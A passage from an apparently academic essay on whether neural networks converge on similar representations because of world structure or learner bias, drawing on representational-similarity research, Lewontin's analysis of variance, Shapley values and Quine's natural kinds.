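Learners that have to predict something get more guidance than this. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a broad family of networks that includes many image classifiers and language models of the GPT type. Such a network turns an input *x* into a list of numbers f(x), and holds another list g(y) for every possible answer *y*. The dot product of the two lists is the answer's score, or *logit*, and the scores determine the probabilities:

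P(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Suppose two networks of this kind have lists of the same length, use every dimension of them, and give exactly the same probability to every answer for every input. It follows that their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch or skew the space but not bend it. In this case the predictions do fix the representation to a considerable extent, with help from the design that the networks share.

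Two networks trained separately never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly matching outputs do not guarantee similar representations. We can picture a network's answers as arrows from the centre of a circle, with the images of each class clustered around their own arrow. We can then build a second network by shuffling the arrows and moving each cluster along with its arrow. Every image is as close to its correct arrow as before, but it has new neighbours, so the cats may now lie beside the trucks instead of the dogs. The two networks' outputs differ only in how they divide the small remaining probability among the wrong answers, and making the arrows longer shrinks that probability towards zero.

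Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect with *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. As they lengthened the arrows from 3 to 18, the divergence between the two networks fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the similarity of the networks' representations never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that a linear map relates them perfectly.

To look for this in training, they also trained the same classifier twice on a standard set of small photographs. In one run the truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters, and in the other it lay between the car and horse clusters. The two networks performed almost equally well (test losses of 1.19 and 1.18), but their similarity was only 0.55. This shows that nearly equal performance does not ensure similar representations. It is weaker evidence about whether nearly equal predictions ensure them, since the KL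 divergence between the two networks was above 1.1. The representations also had only two dimensions, in which clusters arranged in a ring have two neighbours each, so swapping clusters reduces similarity more than it would in a large network.

The follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identifies a kind of closeness that is sufficient. If the logits of two networks are close enough for all answers, including very improbable ones, their representations must be nearly the same up to a linear map. A small KL divergence also implies close logits when no probability falls below some minimum τ, but only through the bound

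(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence at least 23 million. Even when the divergence is 0.0001, the bound guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 2,300, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

The difference matters when engineers train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In the 2026 paper's experiments, students that matched the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence could lose distinctions that were easy to read off from the teacher's representations, while students that matched its logits kept more of them. The teacher's outputs therefore contained the missing information, mainly in the relative probabilities of answers it rated very unlikely. A learner that has only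 examples doesn't get logits. It would need around a million examples to see a one-in-a-million answer once, and its training would barely reward getting that answer's probability right.

In practice, a learner's inductive biases seem to narrow the choice of representation. In a further test on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of different widths, using twenty random starting points for each width, and found that wider networks were more alike in both their predictions and their representations. They suggest that the inductive biases of larger networks promote this similarity.

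### A proof of perfect alignment

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, work out a case in which one such bias can be calculated exactly. They explain a theorem from Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, about *embedded deep linear networks*. A deep linear network just multiplies its input by one matrix after another. This one sits between two fixed matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger network:

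f(x) = M_out · W_D ··· W_2 · W_1 · M_in · x

Training changes only the matrices W_1 to W_D. The correct answer for each input *x* is y = V·x + noise, where *V* is the matrix both networks have to learn. Network A receives Z_A·x instead of *x*, and network B receives Z_B·x. Z_A and Z_B are invertible, so both networks get all the information in *x*, but in different forms, roughly like a photograph and an ideal caption. The two networks may also differ in depth, width, fixed matrices and starting weights. Ziyin and Chuang call two layers aligned if the inner product of the hidden vectors for any two inputs is the same in both layers, up to one overall constant factor.

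The data leave this alignment open because the output depends only on the product of the matrices. Take any invertible matrix *T* and insert it, together with its inverse, between two layers:

W_2 · W_1 = (W_2·T) · (T⁻¹·W_1)

The network on the right gives the same output as the first for every input, so it has the same loss and no test of outputs could tell the two apart, but its hidden vectors are different. Let T = diag(2, ½), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Its inverse halves the first and doubles the second. Suppose two inputs produce the hidden vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the first network, with inner product 1 − 1 = 0. Applying the inverse gives (½, 2) and (½, −2), with inner product ¼ − 4 = −3.75. The vectors for these two inputs are therefore orthogonal in the first network but point in nearly opposite directions in the second.

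Almost every choice of *T* spoils alignment in this way. An invertible 2 × 2 matrix has four free numbers, but one that preserves inner products up to a constant must be a rotation or reflection combined with an overall change of scale, which has only two. A matrix picked at random therefore has probability zero of being one of these. If training stopped at a random point among the best solutions, two networks would practically never be aligned.

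Training does not pick at random, though. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the standard training method, estimates the error on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short step in the direction that reduces it most. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the error with respect to every weight. At a best solution the average gradient is zero, but the gradient for each batch is not, because the labels contain noise, so the weights never quite come to rest. Earlier researchers had found that SGD with step size η behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

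average loss + η × (average squared length of the gradient)

apart from a constant factor in the second term. All the best solutions have the same average loss, so the second term decides between them, however small η is.

For example, let *T* = diag(2, ½). Suppose the target copies its two inputs, W_1 and W_2 both start as the identity matrix, and the inputs and the noise are spread equally in both directions. The second term is then proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the two matrices. This sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 before *T* is inserted and ¼ + 4 + 4 + ¼ = 8.5 afterwards. The gradient noise is more than twice as large at the stretched solution, so SGD tends to drift back towards the unstretched one. A rotation leaves the sum at 4, so SGD does not tend to drift towards any particular rotation.

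In the general case, stretching a hidden direction shrinks the gradients of the weights on one side of it and enlarges those on the other. The total size of the gradients is lowest at a single amount of stretching, where the two sides balance. Ziyin and Chuang apply this to every direction in every layer and combine the resulting balance conditions with the fixed product of all the matrices. When they solve the equations, the fixed matrices and the matrices Z_A and Z_B drop out. Every hidden layer of network A is therefore the same as every hidden layer of network B, up to rotation and scale.

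The proof identifies the solutions that the approximate objective favours, but it doesn't show that SGD reaches them. Experiments by Ziyin and colleagues suggest that it can. They trained two six-layer linear networks separately, each on handwritten digits whose pixels had gone through a different random transformation, and the networks became aligned in every pair of layers. They report the same result for networks with a simple nonlinearity. They also compared two large vision networks, with 86 million and 300 million parameters, and found clearly positive but imperfect alignment.

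### What breaks the alignment

The result depends on conditions that ordinary training often violates. One is the absence of *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. Weight decay balances the sizes of the weights in different layers, whereas gradient noise balances their gradients, and training usually can't balance both at once. Under weight decay alone, the representation still partly reflects the form of the input data. In the simplest two-layer case, if network A receives one coordinate magnified 100 times, its hidden layer still magnifies that coordinate 10 times compared with that of a network given ordinary inputs. Ziyin and colleagues expect practical networks to fall between the two kinds of balance.

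Alignment also fails under *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no noise. In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, the difference w_2² − w_1² stays constant throughout training. If the product of the weights has to reach 4, a network that starts with equal weights ends with 2 and 2, but one that starts with a difference of 15 ends with w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 4. With several hidden directions, such imbalances stretch some directions more than others, as *T* did, and networks with different starting points keep different representations, whereas the noise in SGD removes this dependence on the starting point.

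Under the theorem, changing the units of the inputs has no effect on the final representation, but changing the units of the labels does. This difference surprised Ziyin and Chuang. Suppose the target again copies its two inputs, but network B has to report the first output in centimetres while network A reports it in metres. The equations then imply that B's hidden layer stretches the first coordinate 100 times more than A's does, relative to the second. Yet both networks have the same information and the same task in every sense that a person would care about. Ziyin and Chuang add that nobody has yet confirmed this prediction by experiment.

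The paper lists other ways to lose alignment. The networks may settle at suboptimal solutions, or the loss may curve so sharply around the aligned solution that SGD can't stay there with ordinary step sizes. Each network's inputs may also include features that the labels depend on but that the other network never receives. The proof also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input. This holds when the target is linear, but a linear network trained on a nonlinear target makes errors that vary with the input, and alignment then fails. It is still unknown how far the argument extends to large nonlinear networks.

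### How much of this comes from the learner?

Ziyin and Chuang conclude that convergence in their model is "entirely due to implicit regularization effects". Their reason is that all the best solutions compute the same function, so the three mechanisms that Huh and colleagues proposed (many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simple functions) can't favour one over another, and only the gradient noise can. This is a sound explanation of why SGD ends at an aligned solution when many unaligned ones were available.

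The world still contributes, because the only things left in the equations for the final representation are three facts about the data: the target *V*, the spread of the inputs and the spread of the label noise. Suppose two networks receive the same pairs of independent numbers, but one must report the first number of each pair and the other must report the second. SGD has the same bias in both and brings each to the solution that this bias favours for its task. According to the equations, the first network's hidden layers then carry only the first number and the second network's carry only the second, so the two representations have nothing in common. The bias makes each network's representation independent of its starting point, but the networks converge only if they also have the same target.

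How much the learner's bias matters also depends on how strictly we define alignment. Nielsen and colleagues treat two representations as equivalent if an invertible linear map connects them, and inserting *T* preserves that equivalence. Gradient noise is needed only for the stricter standard, which requires the inner products to match. Linear networks meet the looser standard too easily, since a wide enough layer with random weights is already a linear copy of the input. Nielsen and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about which differences between representations should count.

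The bias in this proof also differs in kind from the one in the reply to Wolpert, and a learner could have one without the other. Goldblum and colleagues argue that networks generalize well mainly because of their design, and point out that they can do so without the randomness of SGD, or even without gradients. This is compatible with the theorem because their claim is about which function a network learns, while Ziyin and Chuang consider which of many equivalent ways a network uses to compute a given function.

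Outside linear networks, the contribution of the data is easier to see. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on artificial data in which the correct label always depended on eight binary features. In some data sets, both networks received all eight features. In others, each network received some that the other did not. A further transformation could also scramble the second network's inputs. As the proportion of unshared features grew, the highest alignment any pair reached fell. A deeper second network could largely overcome the scrambling when the networks shared all the relevant features, but extra depth no longer helped reliably when they shared few.

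The same researchers then tested pretrained vision and language models. They damaged the Wikipedia pictures and captions used to compare the models, deleting characters from the text and replacing pixels with noise. The highest alignment fell again. This test is less direct because the damage affected only the comparison inputs, not the training data. Ziyin and Chuang cite the study as showing that networks trained on completely unrelated data do not align at all. The example with the two reported numbers supports this for linear networks, but Tjandrasuwita and colleagues mainly report a steady decline in alignment as the data have less in common.

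Simon and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute convergence in deep linear networks to the implicit regularization of SGD, and suggest that convergence in more varied settings may ultimately come from shared structure in the data. The second claim is more tentative because nobody has solved those settings exactly.

The artificial data also show that learners can become more capable without converging. When most of the relevant features were unshared, deeper networks still performed better at their task, but their alignment no longer rose consistently with performance and sometimes fell. On real recordings, alignment and performance rose together when the task was to recognise a digit that was both written and spoken (correlations of 0.94 and 0.97). For humour and sentiment in videos, where the words, the voice and the face each carry information of their own, the correlations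 were mostly weak or negative. The idea that learners converge because they are capable therefore needs the condition that their data share the information the task requires.

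## If both are needed, can the credit be divided between them?

Two deep linear networks reliably end up with matching representations only if gradient noise acts on both and they share a target. The noise belongs to the learners and the target to the data. We can say how much of the match comes from each only if their contributions add up to the whole, which depends on how the two causes combine. Anyone who attributes convergence "mostly" to the world or "mostly" to shared bias is assuming that the contributions add up.

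### When shares make sense

A rectangle 5 metres long and 2 metres wide has an area of 10 square metres, and it would be odd to ask how many of these are due to its length. With no length there would be no area, so all ten seem due to length, but by the same reasoning all ten seem due to width. The question is odd because length and width *interact*, meaning the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other. An extra metre of length adds 2 square metres to this rectangle, but it would add 20 to one 20 metres wide.

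Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, but they don't give a fixed division of the credit, because the shares depend on the units. The logarithm of a rectangle's area is the logarithm of its length plus the logarithm of its width. For a rectangle of 5 by 2 metres, these are 0.70 and 0.30, which gives length 70% of the credit. In centimetres they are 2.70 and 2.30, and length's share falls to 54%. It is easier to assign credit for the difference between two rectangles. A rectangle of 5 by 4 metres has twice the area of one of 5 by 2, and the whole difference is due to width, whatever the units.

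The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point in a 1974 paper, later reprinted as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks won't show who built more of the wall. Lewontin thought the dispute over nature and nurture arose because people confused interacting causes with alternative ones. A disorder may have alternative causes, such as a single rare gene in one patient and many ordinary genes in another, and a doctor can try to find out which applies. But every patient's condition depends on both genes and environment, so it makes no sense to ask which of them produced it.

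Every learner that generalizes has some inductive bias and learns from some data, so world structure and inductive bias are not alternative explanations of convergence in the way that copying and independent development are. When two language models agree, an investigator could find out whether one company trained its model on the other's outputs or the two companies arrived at similar results without contact.

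Not all joint causes interact, however. The philosopher Elliott Sober begins *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted as Sober 2010) by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics. Suppose that gravity pulls the particle with a force of 2 newtons and an electric charge pulls it the same way with 3. Removing gravity would reduce the force by 2 newtons and removing the charge would reduce it by 3, which together account for the total of 5. The division works because the pull of gravity is the same whether or not the particle is charged. Reasoning alone can't settle whether world structure and learner bias combine like these forces or like the sides of a rectangle.

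### A table with invented numbers

Suppose we score the convergence of pairs of learners from 0 to 1. Each pair either has or lacks a bias towards a certain kind of structure, and the world may or may not contain that structure. The scores below are invented to illustrate the claim that convergence needs both the bias and the structure.

| | Learners biased towards the structure | Learners without that bias |
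|---|---|---|
| World with the structure | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| World without it | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Convergence is 0.8 with both factors present and 0.1 with neither, a gain of 0.7. Removing either the structure from the world or the bias from the learners lowers the score to 0.1, which eliminates the whole gain. If we credit each factor with the drop caused by removing it, each gets a share of 0.7, and the shares sum to 1.4, twice the gain we wanted to divide. Rescaling the scores, with logarithms or in any other way, would not help, because three of the cells would still be equal and the fourth would still differ.

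Economists have a standard way to make the shares add up, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. We introduce the factors one at a time, note how much each adds, and average over all possible orders. Whether the world's structure or the learners' bias comes first, the first factor adds nothing and the second adds 0.7. Each factor's average is (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35, and the two averages sum to the gain of 0.7.

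The equal split is a convention, though. Shapley showed that his method is the only one that meets a short list of requirements, including that members whose contributions are interchangeable receive equal amounts. The factors in our table are interchangeable, so they must receive equal shares. The shares also don't show how much the score would fall if one factor were removed. Suppose the scores were 0.8 with both factors, 0.45 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. The Shapley shares would again be 0.35 each, but removing one factor would lower the score by 0.35 instead of 0.7. Someone who knew only the shares could not tell which table was true, and so could not predict how learners without the bias would behave.

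A convention for dividing credit can still be useful in court, where damages sometimes have to be divided between two parties whose actions together caused a loss. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines whether courts could do this by comparing causes, and focuses on the several meanings that "A was a more important cause of C than was B" can have. A court may choose one of these meanings because it leads to fair results. Researchers studying convergence have no damages to divide, so if they pick a meaning, they still have to explain what the resulting number predicts.

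The credit could be divided if the table were different. Suppose that the biased learners score 0.3 in the world without the structure, and that the unbiased ones score 0.6 in the world with it, while the other two cells stay at 0.8 and 0.1. The bias then adds 0.2 in either world and the structure adds 0.5 for either kind of learner, so the gain of 0.7 is the sum of their separate contributions, just as the force on the particle is the sum of gravity and electricity. Some cells could plausibly be higher than in the first table. Two learners with the same simplicity bias gave the same labels to unseen strings even when coin tosses had produced the true labels, so a shared bias can make learners agree in a world without structure. Whether the credit can be divided is therefore an empirical question that requires measuring all four cells.

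### What variance measures

Since a single case can't be divided when its causes interact, scientists often divide the differences within a population instead. The usual tool is the *analysis of variance*. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the analysis splits it into parts that go with each factor. In Lewontin's notation, for an organism with a measured trait *Y*,

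Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

where μ is the mean of the population, *G* is the mean of all organisms with the same genes, and *E* is the mean of all those in the same environment. *GE* is whatever part of the deviation remains after adding the effects of genes and environment, and *e* is random error. To apply this to convergence, we can put learners in place of genes and worlds in place of environments.

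In a sample with equal numbers of pairs in each cell of the first table, the mean score is 0.275. Pairs in the structured world average 0.45, as do pairs with the bias, so both averages are 0.175 above the mean. For a pair with both the structured world and the bias, the equation is 0.525 = 0.175 + 0.175 + 0.175 + 0. Dividing up every cell this way and squaring the parts gives one third of the variance to worlds, one third to learners and one third to their interaction.

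These thirds depend on the sample. If 90% of the pairs live in structured worlds, and half of the pairs in each kind of world have the bias, the learners' share of the variance rises to 82%, and the worlds and the interaction get 9% each. If every world is structured, all the variance is attributed to the learners, because nothing else varies. All of it is attributed to the worlds if every learner has the bias and only the worlds differ. The shares change only because the mix of cases does, since the table is the same in every sample.

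Every network trained on ordinary photographs and text has learned from the same world, so the world's structure can't explain differences among these networks. In the small comparison, a language model's architectural family predicted alignment better than its data source did. This is weak evidence about how much the world matters, because the result would have been likely even if convergence were impossible without world structure.

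Lewontin drew the corresponding conclusion for *heritability*, the share of a trait's variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores that better schooling could do little to raise them. Lewontin replied that even a trait with a heritability of 1 could change completely after a simple change of environment, since otherwise nobody could treat inborn errors of metabolism. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) places Lewontin's paper in his long campaign against biological determinism.

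One of these disorders, phenylketonuria, follows nearly the same pattern as the first table. People who inherit two faulty copies of a certain gene can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein, and on an ordinary diet it builds up and damages the brain. A diet low in phenylalanine from birth prevents most of the damage. Genes account for who suffers this damage among people who all eat ordinary food, while diet accounts for it among people who all have the faulty gene. A doctor who took the first comparison to mean that diet was unimportant would miss the treatment.

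Lewontin also showed that the variance due to learners is not what would remain if the world were held constant, though people sometimes describe it that way. The invented table is an example. With equal numbers in each cell, the variance is about 0.092. Putting all the pairs in the structured world removes one source of variation, but the variance rises to about 0.123, because half of the pairs now score 0.8 and the other half 0.1.

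He allowed an exception when the causes add. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so the mix of cases no longer distorts the comparison. But he thought researchers assume additivity far too readily. Some treat it as the simplest hypothesis and appeal to Occam's razor. Others point to a small interaction in their data, but a narrow sample can hide a large one. In the sample with 90% structured worlds, the interaction accounted for only 9% of the variance, although neither factor has any effect in that table without the other.

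Lewontin thought that geneticists should give up "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities" and study the *norm of reaction* instead, a table or curve of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. He drew these curves from old data on the survival of fruit fly larvae at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most of the curves differed in slope and many crossed, so no genotype was best in general. For convergence, the equivalent would be a curve for each kind of learner over a range of worlds.

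Other writers have drawn milder conclusions. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, grants that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, even though it makes no sense to credit either factor in a single case. He argues that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring this and proposes an alternative. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the line between effects and measurable factors. An agricultural trial may show that one variety of wheat does better than another without identifying the gene or soil mineral responsible. Similarly, a machine learning researcher may find that architectural families differ in alignment without knowing whether simplicity bias contributes to the difference.

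### Asking with a contrast

Someone strikes a match in a kitchen, and it lights. If we ask why it lit when the match beside it did not, the answer is that someone struck it, since both matches had oxygen. If we ask why it lit when a match struck in a vacuum chamber did not, the answer is the oxygen. Philosophers call this *contrastive explanation*, which means explaining why one outcome occurred and not another. The case chosen for comparison, called the *contrast*, determines which of the many causes belongs in the answer.

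The same is true of convergence. Suppose that two learners share the bias, learn from the structured world, and converge. The question of whether the world or the bias explains this has no answer. But we can answer why this pair converged when another pair did not, if the two pairs differ in only one factor. The answer is the bias if the second pair learned from the same world without the bias, and the structure if the second pair had the same bias but learned from a world without the structure.

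A contrast doesn't help divide the credit if the pairs differ in both bias and structure. The pair with neither scores 0.1, and so do the two pairs with only one. Both differences then belong in the explanation of the 0.7 gap, and nothing in the table shows how to divide it between them. The contrast must also be specific. "Learners without that bias" might mean learners with no settled preferences or learners that strongly prefer something else, and the two kinds could behave quite differently.

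Several general questions remain well posed even when the factors interact:

- How much would convergence change if one factor changed and the other stayed at a stated level? For biased learners in the first table, adding the structure to the world raises the score by 0.7. For unbiased learners it makes no difference.
- Do the factors interact? They do if the structure makes more difference to one kind of learner than to the other. In the first table the two differences are 0.7 and 0, whereas in the additive table both are 0.5.
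- In a named collection of worlds and learners, how much of the variation goes with differences among the learners? This has an answer for each collection, but the answer need not hold for another.
- For a given world, over what range of learners does convergence stay high?

The list excludes "What share of this pair's convergence comes from the world?" because that question has an answer only if the factors add. It also excludes "Which factor matters more?" unless the person asking specifies a collection of cases or a contrast.

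Wentworth and Harwood may disagree partly because they are comparing the actual situation with different alternatives, and both could be right about their own comparison. If the alternative is a world whose distant parts depend on every detail of one another, it is easy to see how much our world contributes by having compact summaries. How much human beings and present-day networks have in common is easier to see when the alternative is very alien learners in our own world.

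The two explanations still disagree about how learners without the usual bias would score. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a wide variety of learners in our world will find the same summaries, so these learners should also score high in the table. Someone who explains convergence by shared bias expects them to score low, as in the invented numbers. This disagreement is about the last question on the list, which doesn't require dividing the credit into shares. Evidence from learners that all have the usual bias can't resolve it.

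Lewontin's discussion of *canalisation* suggests how both sides could be misled. Many traits hardly vary under the conditions a species has usually met but vary widely outside them. Convergence could be similar. If networks of the familiar designs agree despite their differences, the reason might be that a great many designs would agree, or that the familiar ones all lie within a range where design happens not to matter. We can't tell these possibilities apart without testing designs outside that range.

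### How the world selects learners

The table pairs any learner with any world. In nature they don't combine so freely, because the world helps to determine which learners exist. Lewontin mentions a corresponding problem in genetics: animals whose genes make them sensitive to heat may seek out cooler places, so genes and environment no longer vary independently. In another of his examples, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the people they turn away earn less. In an analysis of variance, "economic success" would then appear heritable.

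Suppose that, for a similar reason, every learner in a structured world has the bias and no learner in an unstructured world does. An observer would see only scores of 0.8 and 0.1. These scores fit the table in which convergence needs both factors, but they also fit the additive table, a table in which only the structure matters, and one in which only the bias matters. The tables differ only in the two cells that never occur, so more observations of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

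The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave the best-known reason to expect such a correlation. In "Natural Kinds", he begins with the fact that learning requires some prior sense of which things are alike. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If all things seemed equally alike to the animal, the first reward would give it no reason to treat one new thing differently from another, so it could never form a habit. In our terms, this sense of similarity is an inductive bias. Quine then asks why it fits nature well enough for our predictions to come out right so often. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he answers that in so far as it fits, it is "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection", since creatures with a badly fitting sense of similarity would make harmful mistakes, such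 as eating the wrong berries.

Quine thought that the fit was imperfect and that the bias could change. He held that our standards of similarity change as we grow up, and that science eventually replaces them with others that depend on theory. For example, people group things by colour from infancy, which is useful for an animal choosing fruit, but chemistry and physics rarely sort things that way. *Evolution Quotes* argues that Quine is roughly right, but that we inherit only dispositions to form judgements of similarity, not the standards themselves. If so, people share a standard partly because they grow up with similar experiences, and the world contributes through both selection and learning.

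The psychologist Roger Shepard turned this idea into a quantitative law in 1987. He collected experiments in which people or animals learned a response to one stimulus, such as a particular colour or tone, and experimenters recorded how often the response carried over to others. He used these data to place the stimuli in a "psychological space", where stimuli lie close together if responses readily carry over between them. In case after case, the probability that a response carried over fell roughly exponentially with distance in this space. Shepard derived the curve by assuming that an animal that finds an edible berry takes it to belong to a region of similar edible things, but doesn't know how large the region is or where its edges lie. Averaging over the possible regions gives an approximately exponential decline. He suggested that evolution might have built this rule into all sentient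 organisms, because the world does contain kinds of things that share important properties.

Shepard's law could hold for every animal without making their concepts agree. It describes how generalization declines with distance in a psychological space, and each species has its own space. Bees see ultraviolet light and cannot see red, so two flowers may be close together for us and far apart for a bee, even though both species follow the same curve. If Shepard is right, selection by the world has made how learners generalize much more uniform across species than the features they generalize over.

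### Selection by engineers

People select neural network designs partly for the reason Quine gives, since a design that predicts badly soon goes out of use. But they also select for other things. Huh and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's idea of the *hardware lottery*, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available computers and not because it is better than its rivals. The usual example is graphics chips, which engineers developed for video games and which happened to be very good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. Designs that need other operations run slowly on these chips, so fewer people try them. If most of today's networks share a bias for this reason, the bias comes from the chip industry and has nothing to do with dogs, emeralds or any other subject the networks learn about.

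The preference for human-like systems, which Huh and colleagues call a sociological bias, makes agreement between people and networks hard to interpret. Biologists have a similar problem when they compare species. Although a dolphin's ancestors lived on land, it resembles a shark because water slows any fast swimmer that isn't streamlined. A dolphin resembles a porpoise mainly because they inherited their shape from a common ancestor. Only the first resemblance is good evidence that water favours that shape. Agreement between a person and a network is between these two cases. The network has no human ancestors, but people chose its design, wrote most of the text it learned from, and decided which versions to keep.

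The same doubt applies to comparisons with brains. Huh and colleagues report that networks trained on images align substantially with the activity of biological visual systems, and suggest that both face similar tasks and data. They observe that evolution shaped human vision for tasks such as recognising objects and separating them from their background, and that people train networks on the same tasks. A shared task can explain the alignment even if brains and networks have little hardware in common. But the task is shared because people chose it, and a network built for another purpose might not divide a scene into the same objects.

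### Does a bias that the world caused belong to the world?

If natural selection gave us our sense of similarity because it fits the world, we could argue that this sense is just an indirect effect of world structure. Sharks and dolphins both need streamlined bodies to swim fast, so the water explains why their bodies are alike. In the same way, if any process of trial and error in our world would eventually produce learners with a certain simplicity bias, then the world explains both why they have the bias and what they learn with it. We would then expect future learners to share the bias, even if their makers never copied it from existing ones.

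One argument for treating world structure and learner bias as separate is that two learners with the same bias and the same data will learn the same things, whether the bias came from evolution or from an engineer's arbitrary choice. The history of a bias helps to explain which learners exist, but it makes no further difference to what they do. A bias can also outlast the conditions that produced it, as when an animal moves to a new habitat and keeps its old preferences. And an engineer can change a network's bias without changing the world, which would be impossible if one were part of the other.

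In *Natural Kinds and Naturalised Kantianism*, Massimi (2014) favours a philosophical view close to the claim that convergence needs both factors. Quine asked why induction succeeds, and realists answer that our categories follow the causal structure of nature. Massimi objects that more than one causal structure can be compatible with the same cluster of observed properties, so success alone doesn't show that we have found the right one. On Massimi's view, nature supplies fairly stable clusters of properties, and we need concepts to have comprehensible experience of them. Those concepts don't add anything to nature's causes, nor do they reflect a world already sorted into kinds. This leaves open whether a different kind of mind could make sense of the same clusters with other concepts.

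Tracing the bias back to the world doesn't make the credit divisible either. Suppose that half of all learners would have the bias without selection, and that selection in a structured world raises this to 90%. With the values in the first table, average convergence is 0.1 in the unstructured world and 0.73 in the structured one, so the world's total effect is 0.63. To isolate the part that works through selection, we could change the world first and leave the learners as they were. Convergence then rises to 0.45, and selection adds the remaining 0.28. But if we change the learners first, convergence stays at 0.1, and the change of world then adds all 0.63. Selection's share is therefore 0.28 or zero depending on the order, just as the shares of structure and bias depended on the order before.

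The better answer depends on what we want to predict. For two learners that already exist, it is clearer to treat their bias as a separate cause, since we can examine it and sometimes change it. For learners that don't exist yet, we can reasonably credit the world with the part of the bias that selection would produce again. This argument from selection has limits. Selection for accurate prediction favours biases that have helped with problems learners have already met, so it can't have removed a colour concept that will first cause mistakes in 2030. The argument also doesn't support biases that spread because they suited graphics chips or human tastes. A learner that ran on different hardware, and whose makers didn't care whether it resembled us, would still have to predict well to survive, but there would be no reason for it to share those biases.

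## What do experiments that vary one factor at a time show?

Selection may never pair some kinds of learner with some kinds of world, but an experimenter can, for example by training an ordinary network on random labels. Most experiments of this sort change only the world or only the learner, and so fill a single row or column of a table like the invented one, but a few change both.

### A grid of biases and targets

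In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied both factors in a larger version of the puzzle with three-digit strings. There are 128 strings of seven binary digits, and a target function labels each one 0 or 1. They trained a network on 64 of the strings until it labelled them all correctly, then had it label the other 64. There are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to label those, all of which fit the training data.

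Mingard and colleagues varied the world by choosing targets of different complexity, which they estimated by how far a standard compression method shortened the list of 128 labels. To vary the learner, they changed its *prior*, here the probability that the network computes a given function before training, when its weights are random. Ordinary networks have a prior that strongly favours simple functions. Earlier work had suggested that this explains their success, but researchers could barely change the prior, so some other property might have been responsible. Mingard and colleagues changed it by using neurons with an S-shaped response (the tanh function) and drawing the starting weights from a bell curve of adjustable width. At a width of 1, the prior resembles that of ordinary networks. At a width of 8, the network is chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer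 to layer, and the preference for simple functions is weaker. The network's design, ten layers of 40 neurons, stayed the same.

For comparison, they added a learner with no bias at all, which picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. The errors on the unseen strings had this pattern:

| | Strong simplicity bias (width 1) | Weaker simplicity bias (width 8) | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
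| Simple target | Low | Much higher | About 50% |
| Very complex target | High | High | About 50% |

Weakening the bias hurt prediction a lot when the target was simple and very little when it was complex, so bias and target interact. Bias explains why the strongly biased network predicted a simple target well when the chaotic network did not, while the change in target explains why the strongly biased network did well on a simple target and badly on a complex one. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25% or 50% of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

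The chaotic network fails on simple targets because complex functions far outnumber simple ones, even though its bias toward simplicity is still strong. It is about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. But the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.2K), and the functions of complexity 120 are together 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

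A further test makes it more credible that the bias itself helps. Mingard and colleagues barred the random learner from using functions above a certain complexity. Its error was lowest when the limit equalled the target function's complexity, and rose steadily as they raised the limit. Raising it made little difference to the strongly biased network, which seldom chose the more complex functions anyway.

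The researchers could also predict how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be. They multiplied the prior, which depends on the network and not on the data, by a term for how well functions of each complexity fit the data, which doesn't depend on the network. The result matched the main trends in the trained networks. World structure and learner bias are therefore separable here in the sense that we can measure each without the other. But we can't divide the credit for the result between them, because the two terms are multiplied.

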